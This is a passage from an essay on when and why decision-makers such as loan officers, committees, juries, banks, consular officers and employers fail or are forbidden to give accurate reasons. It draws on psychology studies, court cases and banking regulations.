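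These studies cast doubt on whether judges and magistrates always weigh everything they should. They don't show that the judges were wrong about their own reasons, because the traffic judges never gave an account of those reasons that anyone could check.

### Honest mistakes and lies

The officer who confirmed the refusal on the score alone later told the applicant, "I had concerns about affordability." She might have been lying, remembering that she looked only at the score but mentioning affordability because it sounds more responsible. She might have been careless, picking "affordability" from a menu of standard reasons without asking herself whether it was true. Or she might have opened the file when the complaint arrived, seen the high rent, and sincerely come to believe that it had worried her at the time.

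The applicant hears the same sentence in every case, but the lender should respond to each differently. It can discipline an officer who lies, and it can remove the menu, but neither measure will do much about a sincere mistake. Telling an officer to be honest doesn't help if she already thinks she is. She may also be more convincing than a liar, because she has nothing to hide and won't mind further questions.

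The distinction also matters when people investigate complaints. An investigator looking for dishonesty may interview the officer, find her open and consistent, and conclude that her explanation is reliable. A better check is a record that doesn't depend on her memory. If the lender's software shows that she had the file open for six seconds and never viewed the page listing the applicant's rent and debts, the rent can't have been her reason, however sincerely she says it was. If she did view the page, the record can't show whether the rent was her reason.

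The officer can easily explain her reasons, but her explanation may be wrong without her noticing. This differs from the difficulty of many skilled people who can't put their reasons into words at all.

### Whether a false account can still be a good justification

Affordability might be an excellent reason to refuse the applicant even if it played no part in the officer's decision. Suppose that after rent, debts and the new repayment she would have £40 a month left for food. A careful lender would refuse her whatever her score. The officer's statement would then justify the refusal, even though it would be false as an account of what caused it.

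A justification like this is useful. If a second officer reviews the complaint and refuses the loan because of these figures, affordability is the true reason for the new decision, and the applicant can challenge it.

Those who think the law should be concerned with justification rather than what went on in an official's head would add that judges work in much the same way. A judge may reach her conclusion by a hunch and then look for legal grounds. If she finds good ones, an appeal court will uphold the ruling. If she can't find any, she is supposed to change her mind, so the search for reasons rules out some hunches.

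This defence depends on the test being hard to pass. A legal ruling has to fit statutes and earlier cases, and the losing side's lawyers will look for mistakes in it. A loan officer who needs a reason to refuse someone can usually find one, because most files contain something unfavourable. If the rent had been low, she could have mentioned the change of job. If Nisbett and Wilson's theory is right, people also settle on whichever reason seems most plausible, so the fact that affordability is a sensible reason for refusing is little evidence that it was her actual reason.

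A reason that is good in itself can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the officer refuses two people who would each have £40 a month left, and approves two others in exactly the same position. Only the two she refuses have foreign accents. "I had concerns about affordability" would justify each refusal taken alone, but it wouldn't explain why she treated the two pairs differently. She might not know why herself, and someone who saw only one file couldn't tell that she had. An official therefore needs both to have good reasons and to apply them to everyone.

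Giving a false reason may change how the officer decides in future. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then tricked some of them into thinking they had taken the opposite side. Many didn't notice, and explained a view they hadn't expressed. A week later their opinions were still closer to that view, especially if they had given reasons for it. An officer who tells one applicant that affordability worried her may start paying attention to affordability. Her explanation would then be more accurate for later applicants, but still false for the one who received it.

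### Checking officials' reasons

An organisation can use the psychologists' method to check whether its officials give accurate reasons. The lender, for example, can change a file and see whether the officer's decision changes. Asking her, after she confirms a refusal, what would have changed her mind is a useful start. But the lender can learn more from changing the file, because her answer is also a report about causes and she could get it wrong for the same reasons.

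Suppose it makes four versions of one application, with a score of either 560 or 610 and a budget that is either tight or comfortable. It gives each version to 50 officers, who don't know that the others exist. The results might look like this:

| | Tight budget | Comfortable budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 560 | 47 of 50 refuse | 46 of 50 refuse |
| Score of 610 | 7 of 50 refuse | 5 of 50 refuse |

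Lowering the score adds about 80 percentage points to the refusal rate, while tightening the budget adds between two and four points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 30 of the 47 officers who refused the first version wrote that affordability was the reason, most of those 30 were probably wrong. The lender would then have good reason to stop sending applicants that explanation unless the officer had recorded, before deciding, which figures concerned her.

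The lender still couldn't tell which of the 30 were mistaken. A few may have read the budget carefully and refused because of it, and would have refused at 610 as well.

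## Expert judgements and group votes that lack statable reasons

A loan officer can decide well, remember accurately and answer honestly, and still have no good explanation for her decision. She may rely on a skill she can't put into words. Or she may sit on a committee where each member has a clear reason for their vote but the committee as a whole has none.

### Skills that people can't describe

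Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that people know things they can't put into words. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride well. Polanyi explained this by saying that skilled people rely on details without attending to them. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses. Similarly, we can recognise a friend at a glance, but our description of him would fit millions of other people. Polanyi thought doctors recognise diseases in this way too, which is why medical students have to practise at the bedside as well as learn lists of symptoms.

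Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of recognition in radiologists. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, they showed 23 radiologists mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), each for a moment. Some came from women who had been given the all-clear but were later found to have cancer. The radiologists did better than chance at telling these images from normal ones, even when there was no visible sign of cancer.

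Radiologists can detect abnormal mammograms at a glance, though not with great accuracy. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment by Evans and others that scored radiologists on a scale where 0 means guessing. The radiologists scored about 0.7 after viewing an image for a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds. If half the images are abnormal and a radiologist leans towards neither answer, those scores correspond to being right about 64% and 69% of the time. The experimenters also showed radiologists images for half a second and asked them to mark the abnormality on a blank outline, but their marks were no better than chance. A radiologist in that position could truthfully tell a patient that something looked wrong, but could not say where.

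Radiologists may form two kinds of first impression, according to *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*. One comes from a particular spot in the image and guides the eye to it. The other comes from the overall texture of the breast, so the radiologist has no lesion to point at. In practice, radiologists study images for much longer and usually write down what they find, so these experiments isolate only one part of their judgement.

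Experienced people can also act without weighing alternatives. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents. Of the 156 decisions they examined, Klein and colleagues found evidence that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12%. In over 80%, he recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and did what people usually do in such situations. (These figures rely on the commanders' own accounts, and people can be wrong about how they decided.)

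Such a commander may be unable to say why he chose one plan over another, because he never considered another. He can truthfully say that it looked like a certain kind of fire, but that doesn't explain what made it look that way. Similarly, an officer who has read loan applications for twenty years may sense that something is wrong with a file. "It didn't look right to me" could accurately describe why she refused the loan, but the applicant couldn't act on it.

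### What happens when people look for reasons

The lender could require the officer to work out her reasons before she decides, but this might change her decision, and not always for the better. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. In a second study of 243 students' preferences among college courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

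JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* summarises the suggested explanation, which is that looking for reasons draws attention to features that stand out but don't matter. Someone who just tastes a jam may respond to everything about it. If she has to give reasons, she might mention the lumps because they are easy to describe, and then rate the jam lower because of them.

The same thing could happen to the loan officer. Suppose she has a vague but well-founded suspicion about one applicant and none about another. When she has to give reasons, she notices that the second applicant recently changed jobs, and refuses him instead of the first. Her explanation to him would be true, because the job change decided the case, but the lender would have got a better explanation by making a worse decision. If she had followed her suspicion and looked for reasons afterwards, the decision might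 have been better and the explanation a rationalisation.

This complicates but doesn't refute the argument that officials decide better when they have to give reasons, and the proposal that officers write a sentence of reasons before they see the score. The students weren't trained tasters, and the experiment treated expert taste as the right answer, whereas a lender can eventually see who repays. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also accept that a changed attitude isn't harmful in itself and might be better informed, though they argue that the change can have bad consequences. If the officer's feeling about a file comes from the applicant's surname, having to find another reason may improve her decision.

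### Finding the clues, or checking the results

Experts can often give more reasons than they first think. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes a lieutenant at a house fire who sensed that something was wrong. The lieutenant turned out to have noticed that the fire wasn't responding as similar fires did and had then become quieter. Patient questioning might similarly help the loan officer realise that the applicant's payslips resembled a forged set she had seen years before. The applicant could then respond by asking her employer to confirm that the payslips were genuine.

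Polanyi anticipated this reply. He accepted that careful study can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but pointed out that people had the skill before anyone identified them. He also thought such studies were always incomplete, because nobody can learn a skill just by practising its parts separately.

Research on mammograms suggests that how much experts can recover of the basis for their judgements varies. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that breast-screening radiologists needed only a quarter of a second to detect and locate a mass, unlike the radiologists in the experiment by Evans and others. Outsiders may also be able to help identify the basis for a judgement. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* found that software could predict how abnormal an image would first seem to radiologists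 from its measurable features. But, as with the magistrates' bail decisions, the features that predict an impression may not be the ones that produced it.

Even if nobody can find the clues, an organisation can check whether the expert is usually right. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that untrained people did no better than chance on the mammograms, even with unlimited time. So the radiologists' impressions reflect a real skill, and a hospital can measure it by comparing their judgements with later diagnoses.

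A lender could do this too, but only by lending to some people its officer distrusts, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose it approves 200 applicants who gave the officer a bad feeling and 200 similar ones who didn't, and 30 of the first group default but only 10 of the second. The people she distrusted were three times as likely to default, so the lender has a good reason to take her bad feelings seriously. But 170 of those 200 people repaid their loans. An applicant who learns of this record still doesn't know what the officer saw in the application, or how to show that he would repay.

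### A committee without a reason

A lender might hope to get sounder decisions by putting three people in the loop instead of one. Suppose a committee must approve a loan only if the applicant's income is sufficient and her credit history is clean. Its members vote as follows:

| | Income sufficient? | Credit history clean? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
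| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee refuses the loan by two votes to one. Each member has followed the rule correctly and can explain their vote exactly. But the committee can't tell the applicant that her income was too low or that her credit history was the problem, because most members thought her income was high enough and most thought her credit history was clean. A majority does agree that she failed one condition or the other, but that is of little use to her.

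Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, show that it can affect any group that must answer connected questions, and call it the "discursive dilemma". In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. All three vote against it, yet each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour.

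List and Pettit prove that no voting system can solve the problem without giving something up. They require a system to work whatever consistent views the members hold, to give every member equal weight, and to treat every question in the same way, so that the group's answer to each depends only on how members answered that question. No system that meets all three requirements can always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

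The loan committee example shows why. Exactly two members accept each of the statements "her income is sufficient", "her credit history is clean" and "we should refuse her". A system that treats members and questions equally must therefore accept all three or reject all three. The committee then either refuses her while saying she meets both conditions, or approves her while saying she meets neither.

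### Voting on conditions or on outcomes

In practice, groups give up one of the requirements. The members could try to bring their views closer together through discussion, although this may not work. They could let the chair decide, in which case the chair's reasons become the group's. Or they could vote only on the conditions and let those votes determine the result.

If Anna, Ben and Carla vote on each condition, the applicant gets her loan. Voting this way also guarantees a reason for every refusal, because the committee can refuse an applicant only when a majority finds that she failed a particular condition. But the committee now lends to an applicant whom two of its three members would have turned down.

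The guarantee also depends on members voting sincerely. Carla thinks the applicant's income is too low, but can see that she will lose the vote on income. If she pretends to doubt the credit history, the committee will find two to one that it isn't clean, and refuse the loan. The official reason would then have majority support but be false, because Carla doesn't believe it.

The committee could instead keep voting on outcomes and tell the applicant how each member voted and why. She would learn that one member doubted her income and another her credit history, and that she needed to persuade only one of them. This seems to meet the standard for a meaningful explanation, because it explains the result through the members' separate reasons without claiming that the committee had a collective one. But the committee would have to reveal how its members disagreed, and many panels keep their deliberations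 secret.

The problem needn't arise often. If each member were equally likely to vote yes or no on each condition, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9%, would produce it. But an applicant whose refusal letter gives only the outcome can't tell whether the committee had a reason.

### Juries and the Taxquet case

Juries decide some of the most serious questions a person can face, and they usually give no reasons. *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, concerned Richard Taxquet, who was tried in Liège with seven other people for murdering a politician and attempting to murder the politician's partner. After a trial of more than two months, the judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four were about whether Taxquet was guilty of each crime and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered "yes" to all four, and he received twenty years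 in prison.

Under Belgian law at the time, jurors didn't have to give reasons for their conclusions. Before they deliberated, the foreman read them an instruction that ended with the only question they had to answer: "Are you inwardly convinced?"

A "yes" to the questions about Taxquet's guilt could mean that he had carried out the crime, given essential help, or incited someone else to commit it, for example with gifts or threats. Suppose four of the twelve jurors thought he had carried out the crime himself, four that he had only helped, and four that he had paid someone else to commit it. All twelve would have answered "yes", although no more than four agreed on what he had done. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, because the jury gave only its answers.

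The court held that the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't require juries to give reasons. But the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict, which the court called a vital safeguard against arbitrariness. It accepted that other parts of the procedure can make this possible, including:

- guidance from the judge to the jury on the law or the evidence;
- precise questions that form a framework for the verdict;
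- any right of appeal.

In the earlier case of Maurice Papon, a French jury had answered 768 questions, and the court considered them precise enough to make up for the missing reasons. Taxquet's jury answered only four, which weren't precise enough because they had the same wording for every defendant and mentioned no specific facts about him. The indictment didn't specify which evidence the prosecution could use against him, and he had no ordinary right of appeal. The court couldn't tell whether the jury had relied on an anonymous informer whom he had never been able to question. The court found that his trial had been unfair and awarded him €4,000.

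A smaller panel of the same court had gone further in 2009, saying that a verdict should indicate the precise reasons for each of the jury's answers. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* recounts that a Dublin judge then planned to ask a jury for its reasons, and dropped the plan only after the prosecution and the defence objected. The final judgment concentrated on the questions juries receive, which removed most of the pressure for such changes.

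Juries can give reasons, however. Spanish juries already had to state briefly which evidence they relied on and why they considered particular facts proved. Belgium changed its law in 2009 so that the judges and jurors together write down the main reasons after the jury reaches its verdict. Sverre Erik Jebens, one of the judges in Taxquet's case, doubted that this would help, because the professional judges take no part in deciding guilt and might not express what the jurors thought. If he is right, a convicted person could receive clear written reasons that were not the jurors' own.

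In *Case of Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the court had to decide how much a jury can leave unexplained in its verdict. Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children, and the main issue at her trial was whether she had been responsible for her actions. Three psychiatrists first concluded that she had been, but after seeing new evidence during the trial, they all concluded that a severe mental disturbance had left her unable to control what she did. The jury still found her guilty, without saying why it disagreed with the psychiatrists.

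The court held by ten votes to seven that she could understand the verdict. The trial had examined her mental state at length, and a guilty verdict necessarily meant that the jury thought her responsible. The professional judges, who wrote the judgment on her sentence after deliberating with the jurors, also mentioned her determination and the cold-blooded way she had acted. From this she can learn what the jury concluded and a possible reason for it, but not why the jury rejected the psychiatrists' final opinion, which is probably what she most wanted to know.

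These cases offer little support to a lender that refuses to give reasons. Defendants can hear and challenge the evidence before the jury decides, whereas a loan applicant usually sees nothing until the refusal arrives. The court also expects professional judges to give reasons, and loan officers are more like judges than jurors because deciding such cases is their job. The loan committee could still copy the use of precise questions by recording a separate vote on each condition. The applicant whom Ben and Carla turned down would then see that she had passed both conditions, which would give her strong grounds for a complaint.

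## Rules that forbid people to explain

A loan officer can know exactly why she refused an applicant and be able to explain it in one sentence, but not be allowed to. In a few situations, explaining would be a crime. In others, the law lets her explain but doesn't require it, and her employer has told her not to. An applicant who hears "we are unable to give a reason" can't tell which rule applies, although the employer could drop its own policy but couldn't change the law.

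### Reports that customers must not know about

Suppose a florist's cash deposits triple in a month, and she sends most of the money abroad within a few days. Her bank's monitoring software flags the pattern and passes it to an analyst. He reads a year of her statements and finds nothing to account for the money. He writes a report to the authorities, listing the dates, amounts and people she paid, and explaining why he suspects money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime). The bank decides to close her account.

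As the human in the loop, the analyst is very well placed to explain the decision to the florist. He examined her case himself, knows what worried him and wrote it down at the time. Yet the bank tells her in its letter only that it has reviewed her account and will close it.

In the United Kingdom, the analyst could go to prison for telling her too much. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, an employee of a bank, or of another business covered by the money laundering rules, commits the offence of "tipping off" by revealing that someone has made such a report, or that the authorities are conducting or considering an investigation, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* explains to solicitors that the offence depends on what the person knew or suspected about the likely harm.

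American law is stricter about the report itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) forbids a bank's directors, officers, employees and agents to disclose a "suspicious activity report", or any information that would reveal that one exists, unless the rules authorise it. The ban applies even if the disclosure is unlikely to harm an investigation, whereas prosecutors in Britain have to show that harm was likely.

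The reasons for the secrecy are strong. A suspect who learns of a report can move money, destroy records or leave the country. Banks might report less if customers found out, and a violent customer might retaliate against whoever reported him.

A British case shows how seriously courts take the first of these dangers. In June 2018 a Serious Fraud Office investigator telephoned a solicitor, William Osmond, about £4 million that a client had provided towards buying a house in Mayfair. Osmond rang the client the next day, and a week after the investigator's call he flew to Malta to see him. The two then worked out how Osmond should answer the investigators. A jury convicted Osmond of tipping off and of forging a letter that the investigators had asked for, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence.

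In *R v William Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal refused Osmond permission to appeal. Prosecutors only had to prove that damage to the investigation was likely when he spoke, not that he had caused any. The judges added that telling the target of an investigation about it is inherently likely to cause harm, since evidence may disappear.

Osmond passed on a call from investigators, which is quite different from an analyst discussing a customer's deposits to explain a decision. But the analyst often won't know whether anyone is investigating the florist, or how much he could safely tell her. The only risk to him is a criminal record for saying too much, so most people in his position would say too little.

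### What a bank could tell the florist

The American ban covers less than banks' letters suggest. In September 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects the reports, and four banking regulators said that the ban doesn't extend to the "underlying facts, transactions, and documents" behind a report (*Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, 2026). A bank may discuss the dates and amounts of the florist's deposits with her, ask where the money came from, and tell her that it is closing or restricting her account because it suspects fraud. It must not reveal that it has reported her. The agencies accept that a well-informed customer may guess that a report exists, but say that sharing the facts alone doesn't legally count as revealing it.

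A bank can therefore give the florist a meaningful explanation without mentioning the report. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, FinCEN has also said that banks don't have to end a relationship with a customer, no matter how many reports they file on that customer. The bank decides for itself, based on the information it has and its own view of the risk. The deposits led to both the report and the closure, so a true explanation of the closure has to mention the deposits but can leave out the report.

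The bank might write: "We are closing your account because you deposited £41,000 in cash in March, and we could not match it to your business." The florist could reply with invoices for six weddings. If the bank tells her only that it has reviewed her account, she doesn't know whether to send invoices, prove her address or complain about discrimination.

That letter would help an innocent florist a great deal and give a money launderer only a little extra warning. He would learn that the bank noticed the March deposits and perhaps missed the ones in January, and he might split his cash into smaller deposits next time. That is a reasonable argument for saying slightly less, but the launderer already knows from the closure that something caught the bank's attention. The bank can also withhold details of its method, such as how large an increase triggers an alert, because the florist doesn't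 need them to explain her deposits.

If investigators want a suspect to carry on as usual, a bank can leave the account open, so the customer has no closure to ask about. Banks may file a report without taking any action on the account, according to Subject to Inquiry's legal commentary *Talk to Your Customers* (2026).

According to the same commentary, when banks do act, they typically tell customers very little. The joint statement didn't change the law, so American banks may go on doing this. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) argues that regulators should make banks explain closures, since banks are now clearly free to do so. The argument has some force, because a bank can no longer plausibly blame the reporting rules for a letter that contains no facts. Such a duty would also let the analyst explain the deposits without wondering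 whether he was taking an unnecessary risk.

Other American measures have dealt more with why banks close accounts than with whether customers learn the reason. A presidential order of August 2025 called for "fair banking". Final rules published in April and June 2026 then barred three federal regulators from pressing banks to drop customers because of their political or religious views or lawful speech, or solely because they are in a lawful but unpopular business. A customer who suspects that her bank dropped her for her politics still has no general right to be told the reason.

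### The British duty to give reasons

The United Kingdom has gone further, following a political row over Nigel Farage, who said that the private bank Coutts had closed his account because it disagreed with his beliefs. City AM's *Natwest, HSBC, Lloyds face rules change in regulatory shake-up* reports that the head of NatWest, which owns Coutts, resigned over the affair. At the time, the general rules on payment accounts didn't require banks to explain closures.

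HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require banks and other payment firms to give 90 days' notice, instead of two months, before ending a contract made on or after 28 April 2026. In the notice, firms must give reasons that are "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision. They must also tell the customer how to complain to the firm and about any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

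The duty has large gaps:

| Situation | Minimum notice | Must the bank give a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract made on or after 28 April 2026 | 90 days | Yes |
| Older contract | Two months, if the contract allows closure | No |
| Larger business that agreed to opt out | Whatever the contract says | No |
| Customer abused staff, or got the account by giving incorrect information | None, but the bank must write without delay | Yes |
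| Bank can't complete its checks on the customer, or has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime | None | No |

The florist falls into the last row. The bank gives her no reason and no notice, so she also doesn't get the information on how to complain that the notice would have included.

This exception is much broader than the ban on tipping off, because it applies whenever the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone used the account for serious crime, even if an explanation couldn't harm any investigation. An earlier draft required the bank to reasonably believe this. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the regulations (2025) says that the Treasury lowered the threshold to suspicion after financial firms objected that belief would be too difficult to establish.

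Banks have a good reason not to give a suspected criminal 90 days' notice, because they would have to go on handling his money for three months. That justifies closing the account quickly, but not withholding the reasons. Under the regulations, customers who threaten staff can lose their accounts at once but still receive reasons. The Treasury could have treated suspected criminals in the same way, because another clause already deals with conflicting laws. If the duty to give notice and reasons conflicts with a different law, the other law prevails "to the extent of the conflict". Under that clause alone, a bank would explain as much as it legally could. The exception gives banks certainty, since their staff don't have to decide case by case what might amount to tipping off, but it also denies innocent customers explanations that the law would otherwise allow.

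Explaining only the ordinary closures may also make it harder to hide which customers a bank suspects. Imagine that a bank closes 1,000 accounts, 100 for suspected crime, 50 because it couldn't complete its checks, and 850 for ordinary commercial reasons. If nobody gets an explanation, a customer who hears nothing has a 10% chance of being a suspect. If the bank explains the 850 ordinary closures, only 150 customers hear nothing, and two-thirds of them are suspects. A launderer who hears nothing could then infer that the bank probably suspects him. The bank would hide its reports better by telling every customer which facts about the account led to the closure and never mentioning reports. For now, silence is less revealing because banks can still close the many accounts under older contracts without giving a reason.

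According to London Loves Business' *Why small firms can still lose their bank accounts*, banks often cite the ban on tipping off as the reason they say so little. Sometimes they're right, but the ban doesn't apply when a bank closes an account because it no longer wants small cash businesses as customers. A customer with an older contract can't easily find out which kind of closure hers was.

### A visa refusal in El Salvador

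American consular officers, who decide visa applications abroad, usually have to tell a refused applicant which provision of the law makes him inadmissible. If the ground relates to crime or national security, the law doesn't require an explanation or forbid one, so how much the applicant hears depends largely on the government.

Luis Asencio-Cordero, a Salvadoran, had lived in the United States for about ten years and had a wife, Sandra Muñoz, and a child there. Because he had entered the country unlawfully, he had to apply for a visa from El Salvador, and he travelled there in April 2015. In December a consular officer refused the visa, citing a provision about people who intend to engage in certain offences or "any other unlawful activity". Justice Sotomayor later observed that this could mean anything from jaywalking to murder.

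Asencio-Cordero had no criminal record in either country, so the couple could only guess that the officer had taken his tattoos, which included Our Lady of Guadalupe and Sigmund Freud, as signs that he belonged to a gang. They sent the State Department a report by a gang expert, who had concluded that none of the tattoos were related to a gang. The consulate replied that several officials had reviewed the case and that there was no appeal.

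The government gave its reason only after the couple sued, nearly three years after the refusal. It said the officer had relied on the interview, a review of criminal records and the tattoos to judge that Asencio-Cordero was a member of the gang MS-13. It also showed the judge confidential police information, which the couple could not see, and the judge ruled in the government's favour.

In *Muñoz v. U.S. Dep't of State* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government owed Muñoz a reason for refusing her husband a visa because the refusal affected her marriage, and that it had given the reason too late. The Supreme Court reversed in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024). Five justices held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have her foreign spouse admitted to the country, and so no constitutional right to an explanation of the refusal. Justice Gorsuch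 agreed with the result, but because Muñoz had by then received the information she wanted and her husband could apply again.

The three dissenting justices thought the government owed Muñoz the facts behind the decision, but even they would not have let her test those facts in court. They relied on an older ruling under which judges accept any reason that is "facially legitimate and bona fide", meaning legitimate on its face and given in good faith, without examining the basis for it. The dissenters accepted that the belief about MS-13 met this standard whether or not it was correct.

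The couple's experience makes it hard to believe that the government needed to stay completely silent. It eventually described the officer's grounds in one sentence without disclosing the police information. Nobody showed that this sentence would have been too sensitive in 2015, though it may have been. The couple could answer part of the case only because they guessed correctly, and without the man's tattoos they would have had no idea what sort of expert to hire.

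Naming the legal provision is a very weak substitute for an explanation. In a later case before the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, the consulate in Guangzhou had refused visas to one American's sister and another American's mother. The forms gave the basis as "Fraud or misrepresentation". An applicant who reads this doesn't know which of her answers the officer disbelieved, even if she has a document at home that would prove that answer true.

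Without an explanation, an applicant also can't tell whether the officer had a good reason. An officer who investigated carefully and one who relied on a stereotype can send letters citing the same provision. Sotomayor cited an official inspection of the embassy in Bogotá, which found that managers expected officers to average 30 interviews an hour, or two minutes each. In Santo Domingo, managers had failed to review 284 refusals, 23% of those they should have checked over three months.

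Sotomayor also pointed out that officials inside the United States apply the same substantive laws to people seeking permanent residence, and have to give them reasons. If they refuse a married man who can apply without leaving the country, they must tell him which requirements he failed to meet and why, or how they weighed the factors for and against him. Asencio-Cordero might have been able to apply that way if he had originally entered lawfully. Some evidence may be secret wherever the applicant is, so secrecy doesn't justify giving people who apply from abroad so much less explanation.

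### When somebody else sees the evidence

Governments sometimes have to protect their informers as well as their methods. If an informer inside a gang is the only person who could have described a particular meeting, a detailed explanation might get him killed. Governments can give the affected person a partial explanation in several ways, and the right one depends on what has to stay secret.

Delaying an explanation works best when the need for secrecy is temporary. Once the police have arrested a suspect or dropped the case, telling him about the investigation can no longer spoil it. The British tipping-off offence fits this reasoning because it depends on likely harm to an investigation. A permanent ban is easier to defend if the aim is to protect the people who write reports, because a customer may still want revenge years later. But delay doesn't help much with urgent decisions, since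 a florist who waits three years to learn why her bank closed her account may already have lost her shop.

A judge can look at secret evidence in private, as one did in Muñoz's case. The Court of Justice chose a similar arrangement for trade secrets in credit scoring. This gives some protection against invented reasons, because the judge can check whether the file supports what the government says. But she hears from only one side. Suppose the file contains a claim that a man attended a gang meeting on 4 May, when he was actually in hospital. The judge has no reason to ask whether he was in hospital that day, and he doesn't know to tell her because he hasn't seen the claim.

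A lawyer with security clearance could read the file on his behalf and, unlike a judge, argue with the government about it. The lawyer might notice that the informer was paid, or that another document puts the meeting in a different town. But if the lawyer may not discuss the file with his client, he can't ask where the client was on 4 May without giving the allegation away, so he will miss weaknesses that only the client knows about.

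A short summary would solve this problem more easily than a judge or a lawyer, provided it contained at least one allegation that the person could answer. If the government told the man that someone had placed him at a gang meeting in early May, he could produce his hospital records. The informer might still be safe if twenty people were at the meeting, but not if there were only three. How much the government can safely say therefore depends on the case, which is a good reason to have a judge who has seen the file decide how much to put in the summary.

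Watchlists need the same kind of distinction. If police are secretly watching someone, telling him that he is on their list defeats the purpose, and a summary would be as damaging as the full file. A no-fly list is different because a listed traveller finds out when the airline turns him away. Refusing to confirm the listing afterwards hides very little from a terrorist, who will already have guessed, but does a lot of harm to an innocent man with the same name as a suspect, because he can't correct a mistake that nobody will admit. The evidence behind the listing may still need protection, and a judge, a security-cleared lawyer and a summary could each help with that.

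### Fraud checks

Fraud controls create a similar conflict in ordinary commerce. Suppose the loan applicant's credit score is fine, but the lender's fraud software flags her because four other people have applied that week with the same telephone number. The loan officer can see this on screen, but the lender has told the officer never to discuss fraud checks with customers, so the officer tells the applicant that the application "did not meet our requirements".

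Here the explanation that most helps an honest applicant also most helps a criminal. If the officer says "with a different telephone number you would have passed", an honest applicant who lives in a hostel with one shared telephone will realise what has happened and can clear it up in a minute, but a criminal will buy another SIM card.

The explanation about the missed payments doesn't have this problem. Someone who learns that missed payments lowered her score can start paying on time, which makes her a safer borrower and should please the lender. A fraudster who changes his telephone number is just as dishonest and harder to catch. Lenders therefore have a much better case for hiding facts that people can change without becoming more trustworthy, but that case doesn't justify hiding everything about how they make decisions.

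Secrecy may not protect a fraud check for long. Suppose a bank delays any transfer above a secret limit between £1 and £10,000. A fraudster can try an amount in the middle, see whether the bank delays it, and repeat with the remaining range. He will find the limit to the nearest pound in at most 14 attempts. The bank can make this harder by watching for such attempts or by varying the limit, and both work even if it tells honest customers why it delayed their payments.

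The lender could also let people clear themselves without telling them what raised the alarm, for example by asking everyone it flags to visit a branch with a passport and proof of address. The woman from the hostel would get her loan, but she would never learn about the shared number and might have the same trouble with the next lender. If the officer could say "we had difficulty confirming your contact details", the applicant would probably mention the hostel. A professional fraudster would also learn something from this, though less than from hearing about the four other applications.

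Most of these restrictions are the lender's choice. The American joint statement lists disclosures that don't usually reveal a suspicious activity report. One is telling a customer that her bank rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud, such as an altered or counterfeit cheque. The law on these reports therefore can't fully justify a bank's policy of forbidding staff to discuss any fraud check.

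### Employers that give no feedback

Some employers tell recruiters not to give rejected candidates any feedback. A recruiter may then tell a candidate "we cannot provide individual feedback", when the employer has decided not to. Withholding the reasons saves the employer time and perhaps trouble, but it doesn't protect an investigation or an informer.

Lack of time is a fair reason not to explain rejections at the start of a large recruitment round. If an employer rejects 400 applicants and each explanation takes ten minutes, writing them all takes nearly 67 hours. But explaining the decision to three people who reached the final interview would take only half an hour, so time is a poor reason for telling them nothing. An employer could easily have one rule for applications and another for interviews.

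An employer may also worry about being sued. A tribunal could see a clumsy remark about "energy" as a sign of age discrimination, and a polite recruiter might invent a kind reason that contradicts her notes. Saying nothing is safer for the employer, and arguably better for the candidate than a made-up reason. But if the recruiter did reject him because of his age, the policy also keeps him from finding out. The employer has a legitimate interest in preventing misleading remarks, but not in hiding discrimination. It could prevent misleading remarks by having recruiters send candidates the notes they wrote at the interview as they scored each answer.

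Some candidates will argue with any explanation, and a recruiter who gets five angry replies may reasonably wish she had said nothing. The employer can tell candidates in advance that it won't respond to replies. A candidate who learns that he gave no example of handling a difficult customer can still prepare one for his next interview, even if nobody answers his email.

A ban on feedback also hides which recruiters have no feedback to give. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study had almost nothing to tell the candidates marked red, while another manager may have read every answer and made careful notes. Under a no-feedback policy, both managers' rejected candidates receive identical letters, and the employer may not notice the difference between the managers. If the employer required managers to write one specific sentence for each person they rejected, it would soon find out which of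 them could do it.

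## Laws under which a person's involvement removes the duty to explain

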